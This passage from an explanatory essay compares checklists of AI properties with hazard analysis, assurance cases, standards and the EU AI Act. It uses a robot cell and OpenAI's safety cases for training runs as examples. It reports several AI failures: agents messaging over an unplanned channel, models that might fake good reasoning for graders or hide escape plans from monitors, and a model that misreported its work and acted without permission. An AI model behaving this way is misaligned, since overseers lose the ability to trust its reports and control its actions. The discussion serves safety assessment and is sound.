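A command can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the command that stops the robot arm.

| The stop command | In the robot cell | Would a perfect detector prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't come when someone needs it | The arm keeps moving beside a packer | Not if a supervisor has switched the camera off |
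| comes when it does harm | The arm halts abruptly and drops a box on someone | No |
| comes too early or too late | The faster arm needs 1.5 seconds to stop, and the worker arrives after 1.25 | No |
| ends too soon | The arm restarts while a packer is still kneeling behind the pallet | Yes, if the detector also checks before the restart |

The analyst considers robustness only when she looks for causes, as one reason the stop command might not come. She finds the falling box and the faster arm, which a catalogue of AI properties leaves out, as soon as she asks about the command. The control structure would also include the factory's and the supplier's agents, so she could ask what happens if both make changes on the same night.

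But the analyst can only question the commands in her diagram. In the July 2026 incident, agents passed instructions to one another over a message board that nobody had planned. A diagram of the system as OpenAI designed it would not have shown this channel unless the analyst had asked which other channels the agents might open. STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities, so the factory still has to decide which unsafe commands it must prevent and how reliably.

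### Assurance cases

An **assurance case** sets out a claim about a system, the argument for the claim, the supporting evidence, and the underlying assumptions. It is usually called a safety case if the claim concerns safety. Catalogues leave the argument unstated, and Adler and Klaes point out that ordinary safety standards do too. An auditor can check every document that a standard requires, but the standard doesn't include an explanation of why these documents together show that the product is safe. This does no harm as long as products resemble the ones the standard's drafters had in mind, which were mostly simple safety functions in simple surroundings.

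The main claim might be that the robot cell is acceptably safe for everyone who enters it during packing, cleaning and repair, with boxes of up to 20 kilograms. The argument is that the factory has found nearly all the risk and reduced the total below a limit it set beforehand. The table shows some claims that would support this, with invented evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt on record |
|---|---|---|
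| The arm stops before anyone walking towards it arrives | Tests at full speed with the heaviest box: detection and stopping take 1.0 second | Someone who runs arrives sooner |
| The detector misses fewer than one person in a thousand in each group | 3,000 images per group without a miss | All the images date from summer |
| A laser scanner stops the arm if the detector misses someone | 500 trials with the camera covered | The scanner can't see over stacked pallets |
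| The hazard list leaves out little of the risk | Two teams working separately found 36 hazards and estimate that about four are missing | Neither team watched the night shift, and one of the four could be the worst |

Robustness appears in the detector row, but as one claim among several and with its conditions stated. A catalogue has no equivalent of the last row, which requires the factory to explain why it believes it has found the hazards. A critic can then challenge that explanation, for example by asking to spend a night in the hall before anyone signs.

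Adler and Klaes discuss a similar component, which reports whether a worker is in an area. If it uses an infrared camera, its supplier has to assume that the worker is warm and that the camera can detect this warmth through her clothes. These assumptions limit how the factory may use the component. In a hall with welders in padded suits, an infrared camera might fail in exactly the cases where the ordinary camera does, and the factory could see this from the supplier's stated assumptions before buying the component.

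For learned models, they also propose a fixed order of argument. The developer first shows that ordinary software could hardly do the job, then shows that the surrounding design limits the consequences of the model's errors as far as is reasonably practicable, and only then argues that the model itself is good enough. This order brings back the question of whether to use a camera at all.

The factory can also keep checking an assurance case after the sale by attaching a **safety performance indicator**, a running measurement, to each claim. If 20,000 people a year enter the cell and the detector misses fewer than one in a thousand, the scanner should need to intervene fewer than 20 times a year. If it intervenes 60 times, the claim about the detector is false, whatever the results on the 3,000 images.

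Assurance cases have serious weaknesses. Two auditors may disagree about whether to accept the same case, a problem Adler and Klaes discussed at a workshop with industry, accident insurers and standards experts. Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, but a review that Adler and Klaes cite found no plausible justification for relying on these methods in decisions about critical systems. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to write or check such a case, and a supplier may not want to reveal the details that a critic would need.

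An assurance case also doesn't guarantee that anyone has thought hard about the hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the dangers behind the fire, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway. An assurance case does leave a record that investigators can use to find where the thinking failed.

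### How safety engineers use property lists

Safety engineers haven't given up lists of properties. They mostly put them inside a larger argument, after the hazard analysis.

**AMLAS**, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, has six stages, from defining the scope to deployment. Each stage produces part of the assurance case. The developer takes safety requirements from an analysis of the whole system and translates them into requirements for the model's performance and robustness. The training data must then be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced with respect to those requirements. For the robot cell, "complete" means that the data cover the people and conditions in the safety requirements.

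ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's specification on AI safety in road vehicles, works in a similar way. Developers derive requirements for the AI from the vehicle's safety goals and collect evidence for an assurance argument. Properties such as robustness help them make the requirements precise. In November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues judged that standards for cars lagged behind general AI standards because they did not cover data and the whole life cycle well enough. ISO's specification, published a month later, covers both.

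**AI safety concerns** are known weaknesses of AI, such as training data that don't match the conditions of use. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, 2024) proposes that developers systematically show that each concern is absent and use the results as evidence in an assurance case. It tries out the method on a driverless regional train. This comes closest to the supplier's argument, because a train with none of the listed concerns could still have an unlisted one. Unlike in the supplier's argument, though, the results support only one claim in a case that also has to cover the brakes, the doors and the track.

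ISO/IEC have been developing TS 22440, the planned follow-up to ISO/IEC TR 5469, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, whereas a technical report can only inform. In 2022 Adler and Klaes thought that the report was moving towards fixed rules, but the published version also calls for an argument from developers. If the specification keeps this, its users will need something like an assurance case. Until ISO lists the parts as published, no supplier can properly claim to conform to them.

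### Safety cases for the most advanced models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies similar ideas to companies that develop general-purpose models, arguing that they should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It leaves out companies that build products on someone else's model, so it wouldn't require anything of the factory that buys a speed-setting agent.

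A safety case has to address a specific use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer that tries to argue that a general-purpose model is safe for every use at once will soon be relying on general properties again.

OpenAI has avoided this problem by starting with something narrower. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, limits the argument to a single run of reinforcement learning, which has known tasks and takes place in computers the company controls. OpenAI says it should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any such run of its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power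 is hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, gives the procedure:

- The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
- A colleague outside the team that wrote it then writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
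- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can stop the run.
- If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a newly discovered flaw might undermine the argument, OpenAI pauses all the runs it affects.
- Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument holds.

The dissenting report serves the same purpose as the column of doubts in the robot cell's table. The rule about new flaws means that the argument can expire, whereas a certificate for a property usually doesn't. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and hiding a model's written reasoning from the automatic graders that reward it, since a model might otherwise learn to write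 reasoning that looks good. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

Alignment, containment and monitoring could easily be treated as a catalogue of three separate properties. Suppose each fails to prevent one dangerous act in a hundred. If the failures were independent, only one act in a million would get past all three. But a model that wants to escape its isolated environment may also try to hide its intentions from the monitor, so the failures would tend to occur together. A good safety case therefore has to address the three in combination. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI names a relevant property, **monitorability**, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves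 it out. OpenAI also lets its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environment, which tests several protections at once.

Outside observers have seen little of the arguments, so it is hard to judge how good they are. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger behind thezvi isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thinks following them fully would be a great improvement.

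The December proposal would extend the idea to the whole industry. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level, and for the lowest level the criteria would focus on monitorability. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own values, but outsiders can't verify them, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

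### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a list of properties has legal force. Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, set out the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan:

| Article | Requirement | Closest property or activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management system | Hazard and risk analysis |
| 10 | Data and data governance | Data quality, fairness |
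| 11 | Technical documentation | Auditability |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Auditability |
| 13 | Transparency and information for users | Transparency |
| 14 | Human oversight | Controllability |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Correctness, robustness, security |

They worked from a draft, but the final Act keeps these seven topics under the same article numbers. Six of the seven could come from a quality catalogue. Article 9 is different because it requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act therefore doesn't treat the other six as enough.

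The Act's wording is general. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. The details are supposed to come from **harmonised standards**, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a **presumption of conformity**, which means that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. A robustness standard therefore creates no presumption about human oversight, and a general ISO/IEC standard such as 25059 creates no presumption on its own.

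These standards are late. The Commission had asked for them by spring 2025, but by the end of that October only one draft, on quality management, had reached public comment. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws. A finished standard gives providers the presumption only once its reference appears in the Official Journal.

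Under Article 82 of the EU AI Act, if an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the provider to deal with the risk. The Act therefore treats compliance as a condition for selling a system, but not as proof that the system is safe.

### In defence of checklists

Critics of catalogues have shown that satisfying every property in one doesn't prove that a system is safe. Catalogues have other purposes, and for some of these they may be better than the alternatives.

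Checklists make products comparable. If two suppliers report the share of people their systems miss on the same images with the same settings, a buyer can compare the figures directly, which she can't do with two assurance cases that break the problem down differently.

Adler and Klaes, who favour assurance cases, concede that checklists require less reasoning and can therefore be faster and cheaper. This can matter more than how much each inspection proves. Suppose an inspector has 200 working days a year, and a checklist takes her two days per factory while a full review of an assurance case takes twenty. She can visit 100 factories with the checklist or ten with the full review. If a tenth of factories have switched off their cameras, and another tenth have an arm that is too fast for its stopping distance, the checklist finds ten switched-off cameras and no fast arms. The full review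 finds one of each. With these invented figures, the checklist finds five times as many dangers.

How much work a checklist saves depends on the checklist. Brajovic and colleagues find Fraunhofer's catalogue, which is more than 100 pages long, cumbersome in practice. A developer who wants to know whether she has done everything necessary for her data has to consult all six of its dimensions. Brajovic and colleagues therefore propose short forms, or "cards", that follow the steps of development.

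Finally, authorities can enforce a checklist. Whether a system keeps logs is a question of fact, so a company that doesn't keep them can't easily dispute the fine. An authority that fined a company for an unconvincing argument would face a long dispute between experts. Adler and Klaes suggest a compromise in which the law fixes the top level of the argument and the main claims that every provider must support, and the provider chooses the evidence.

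A checklist is also much better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. If a detector misses half of all children, the factory can reject it without further analysis. OpenAI likewise decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad results. According to the company's head of safety systems, whom thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal, the model did worse than its predecessor in two ways: it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. Those two results were enough to hold it back, but good results on both would not have shown that it was safe to release.
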